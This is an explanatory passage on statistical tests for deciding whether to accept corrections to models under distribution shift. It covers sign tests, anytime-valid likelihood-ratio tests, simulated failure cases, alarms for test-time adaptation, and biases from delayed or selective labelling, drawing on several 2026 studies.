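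Most of the 300 labels are unnecessary for comparing the models. With two classes, the difference in accuracy depends only on the patients the models classify differently, about 21 of the 300. The engineer can run both models on unlabelled films and pay for labels only where they disagree. If the corrected model is right on 15 of the 21, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.039, the probability of a result at least that good if the models were equally accurate. The 21 labels do not show how accurate either model is overall, so the better one may still be too inaccurate to use.

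Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use a sign test to decide whether to keep an update to a language model that chooses among fixed options. After training on labelled examples from a new setting, they keep the update only if the p-value on held-out examples is below 0.10 and accuracy on earlier settings falls by at most five points. An update needs at least four wins, meaning held-out examples on which it beats the old model, because three wins out of three happen by chance 12.5% of the time. They test both a half-trained and a fully trained version of each update, so a useless update can have up to a 20% chance of passing.

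On the smaller of two Qwen3 models, this procedure reached 70.5% accuracy and beat the alternatives. On the larger one, it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than they did, which Saeed and colleagues attribute to the cautious acceptance rule.

An ordinary sign test also requires the engineer to fix the number of labels in advance. An engineer who recalculates the p-value after every label and stops the first time it falls below 5% will, given enough labels, accept a useless correction.

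### A test that allows checking after every label

Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, describes a test without this problem. It compares predicted probabilities instead of classifications:

1. Fix the correction and an error level α, such as 5%, before seeing any test labels.
2. For each new patient, record the probabilities that both models give to each possible label.
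3. When the true label arrives, divide the probability that the corrected model gave it by the probability that the unadapted model gave it.
4. Multiply these ratios together as the labels arrive, starting from 1.
5. Accept the correction if the product rises above 1/α, which is 20 here. Reject it if the product falls below α, or equivalently if its reciprocal rises above 20.

An engineer who estimates the correction from a pilot batch of labels cannot also use those labels to test it, as Choi (2026) explains in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*.

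Suppose the unadapted model gives a patient a 10% probability of illness and the corrected model gives 20%. The product of likelihood ratios doubles if the patient is ill and shrinks to 8/9 of its value if the patient is healthy. If the unadapted model is right, the average ratio for this patient is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

The product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. No rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's expected money above 1. If the product had more than a 5% chance of ever passing 20, the gambler could stop at that moment and expect more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. This 5% limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the engineer checks, even if earlier results influence which patients the engineer labels next. By the same argument with the models exchanged, the test has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting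 a correction that is exactly right.

The logarithm of the product is the corrected model's total advantage in log loss. The product passes 20 when its logarithm passes about 3.0, so dividing 3.0 by the logarithm's average change per label gives a rough estimate of how many labels the test needs. The table assumes the two models predict 10% and 20% for every patient.

| True share of ill patients | Average change in the logarithm per label | Approximate labels needed | Usual result |
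|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.037 | 82 | Reject |
| 14.5% | 0 | No clear trend | Either |
| 16% | +0.012 | 250 | Accept |
| 20% | +0.044 | 67 | Accept |
| 30% | +0.125 | 24 | Accept |

The correction, which assumes a share of 20%, predicts better than no correction whenever the true share is above about 14.5%. If the true share is 16%, the test usually accepts the correction even though 20% is wrong. Quick acceptance doesn't show that the correction is accurate either. The test needs the fewest labels when the true share is 30%, because the correction is then off by ten points while the unadapted model is off by twenty.

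"Better" here means lower log loss. With a 50% cut-off, both models classify every patient as healthy, so accepting the correction would not change any classifications.

Choi proves that the 5% limit on false acceptance holds whenever the average ratio is at most 1, which in this example means a true share of 10% or less. Between 10% and 14.5%, the correction is worse than none, but the limit no longer applies. The test would accept the correction roughly 15% of the time at a true share of 12% and roughly 40% of the time at 14%, although at 14% the two models are almost equally good.

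Choi's variant for ignoring tolerable changes can close this gap. The engineer replaces the unadapted model in the ratios with one that predicts the largest tolerable share, here 14.5%. The chance of accepting the correction is then at most 5% at every share where it is worse than no correction. However, accepting it at a true share of 20% takes about 270 labels instead of 67.

### When a different kind of shift produces the evidence

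A product above 20 is evidence that the corrected model predicts better, but it does not identify the cause of the shift. Choi demonstrated this with simulated numerical outcomes. The unadapted model predicted a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. One type of correction moved the mean by an amount that varied somewhat with the input, and another multiplied the variance by 1.8. Each row of the table summarizes 5,000 runs of up to 200 labels.

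| What really changed | Correction tested | Average change in the logarithm per label | Runs that accepted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mean up by 0.45 | −0.174 | 3% |
| Mean up by 0.45 | Mean up by 0.45 | +0.174 | 100% |
| Mean up by 0.45 | Mean up by 0.9 | 0 | 82% |
| Mean up by 0.45 | Variance × 1.8 | +0.006 | 62% |
| Mean up by 0.6 | Variance × 1.8 | +0.066 | 97% |
| Variance × 1.8 | Mean up by 0.45 | −0.174 | 14% |
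| More extreme values, same variance | Variance × 1.8 | −0.072 | 19% |

When the mean moved by 0.6, the test accepted a correction for extra noise in almost every run, although the noise had not changed. The model still predicted the old mean, so outcomes far from it looked like extra noise. The correction improved the predictions, but shifting the predicted mean would have improved them more.

The last two rows are more worrying because the correction made predictions worse on average. With more extreme values, 72% of the false acceptances each came from a single observation large enough to cross the boundary alone. Doubling the right correction to the mean did not improve predictions on average, yet the test accepted it in 82% of runs.

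A correction can also pass this test because of a fault that the model already had in the source. When the unadapted model understated the variance by a factor of 1.8 and nothing else was wrong, the test accepted the variance correction in 99.7% of runs. An engineer can check for this by running the same test on held-out source labels. If the correction passes there too, the original model needs recalibrating, and the target result is not evidence of a shift.

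### Choosing among several corrections with few patients

An engineer may know the direction of a shift but not its size. For this case, Choi fixes several corrections in advance, calculates a product for each and tests the average of the products. With five candidate changes to the mean, one of them in the wrong direction, the average passed 20 in every run after a median of 19 labels, compared with 16 for a single correction of the right size. Acceptance supports the set of corrections as a whole. The 5% limit would no longer hold if the engineer tested only the largest product.

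Ordinary comparisons have the same problem. If ten useless corrections each have an independent 10% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in hospitals with very few labelled patients. Each candidate combines a pretrained model, a way of updating it, a rule for using the labelled patients and a choice of input data. The method fits each candidate on some of the patients and scores it on the others. It then mixes a weighted combination of the candidates with a simple default. The default gets more weight when there are few positive patients, or when leaving one of them out changes the ranking.

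In an intensive-care unit outside the training data, each task had 64 labelled patients, half of them positive. AutoAdapt averaged an AUC of 0.701 over six tasks, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative. Wang and colleagues report AUC, which does not measure how many patients the models would misclassify. The study also has no strictly unadapted model, because the pretrained models learned to predict outcomes different from the target ones.

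Choosing the candidate with the highest held-out score often did badly, and could be worse than always using one fixed candidate. With only one positive patient, AutoAdapt always kept the default, which is sensible because holding that patient out leaves no positive examples to train on. In a test on one task, AutoAdapt did better than both fixed baselines with four or more positive patients.

On MIMIC-IV, another set of hospital records, each choice relied on one to six positive patients. AutoAdapt's average AUC was 0.877, while the alternatives ranged from 0.519 to 0.585. Such a large gain from so few patients needs independent confirmation, particularly because the researchers also used MIMIC-IV to develop the method.

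### Alarms for a model that keeps changing

Test-time adaptation changes the network with every batch, so there is no single correction to accept or reject. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) therefore track the average loss of the changing network. When labels arrive after each batch, they calculate a lower limit on this average that holds at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the sum of a chosen tolerance and an upper limit on the original network's source loss. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' error levels. The labelled version requires only a bounded loss and independent data.

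This alarm compares performance in the target with performance in the source. It can therefore go off when the adapted network performs better than the unadapted one would, or stay silent when it performs worse. To detect a harmful correction, an engineer would also have to run a frozen copy of the original network and track the difference in loss between the two.

Without target labels, Schirmer and colleagues use the network's uncertainty as a substitute for its errors. Suppose that 6% of source inputs are uncertain but correctly classified, and that 30% of target inputs are uncertain. They would then infer that at least 24% of target classifications are wrong. This inference fails if the share of target inputs that are uncertain but correctly classified exceeds 6% by more than the share that are confidently misclassified. The method can therefore raise a false alarm if a new scanner makes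 the network uncertain about images that it still classifies correctly.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed another alarm that works without target labels. It is designed for tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of synthetic tables and then take a labelled source table as part of their input. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled source examples. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the source, which keeps the loss on the source examples high, but the conflict weakens and the loss falls further when the batch is very different.

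The alarm goes off when the loss is lower than in nearly all of K trial runs with source batches. If the inputs have not changed, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), which is 6% when α = 5% and K = 99. This limit holds only if the settings are fixed in advance, so it does not cover the main benchmark, where the researchers chose learning rates using batches they knew had shifted. Their proof that the loss falls applies only to extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets they checked met the proof's condition.

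Nguyen and colleagues report that across 14 datasets the method detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 others, and raised few alarms on harmless ones. They also tested a version of the model TabPFN that its developers had trained to cope with shifts. That version was measurably worse on three datasets and did not make any of the harmful shifts harmless. Nguyen and colleagues argue for running a detector before any such adaptation. But an alarm cannot show whether the adapted model would do better, and finding that out still takes target labels.

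### Labels that arrive late or only for some patients

Late labels describe the population as it was when the patients arrived, so a correction can pass the test after it has stopped being useful. The order in which labels arrive can also mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, as the unadapted model predicts, and the hospital learns of each illness within weeks but confirms that a patient is healthy only after a year. The first labels are then all positive, and the product passes 20 after five of them. With all 100 labels, it would be about 0.026, low enough to reject the correction. The engineer can avoid this problem by processing patients in the order they arrived and waiting for each result.

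Selection has a similar effect. If doctors order a biopsy because of symptoms that are not in the model's inputs, ill patients may be twice as likely as healthy ones to get a label. If the true share of ill patients is 10%, their share among labelled patients is then 18%, and a correction to 20% would probably pass the test.

If doctors choose which patients to label using only the model's inputs, Choi's error limit still holds, but only for the kinds of patients they chose. A hospital that takes biopsies only from flagged patients learns nothing about the illnesses the model misses. Labelling a random tenth of the unflagged patients and counting each one ten times would provide that information, but would increase the variance of the error estimate.

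When labels are expensive, it can help to choose which inputs to label. In the blood-test example, if label shift really occurred, accepting the label-shift correction would take about 24 labels from randomly chosen patients, but only about 13 from patients who tested positive, because the two models' predictions differ most for those patients.

### Using labels to improve the model

An engineer could also use the labels to estimate the target's class proportions directly. Although 67 labels are typically enough to accept a good correction fixed in advance, they give an imprecise estimate of these proportions. If a class's true share is 20%, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points. In simulations by Choi, a reliable correction from prior knowledge did better than one re-estimated from a small batch of labels.

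Retraining usually needs even more labels. In the study by Wang and colleagues, retraining the whole network on 64 patients gave an average AUC of 0.655, compared with 0.548 for training only a new final layer. With one to six positive patients on MIMIC-IV, retraining the whole network was slightly worse, at 0.560 compared with 0.567.

Labels can also guide a network that is already adapting to unlabelled inputs. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, request a label only when many predictions in a batch are confident compared with recent batches. They then label the image whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly updated copy of the network. On ImageNet-K, which contains naturally shifted images, the error rate was 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used a label in every batch. The chosen images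 are not a random sample, so their labels cannot simply be used to estimate the network's overall error rate.

The same labels can train and test a correction if each label is used in the test before it is used to update the model. Choi simulated this by re-estimating the size of a change in the mean from earlier labels only. The correction passed the test in every run, after a median of 25 labels, compared with 16 when the right size was known from the start. Passing shows that the updating procedure beat the unadapted model, but it is weaker evidence for the final version of the correction.
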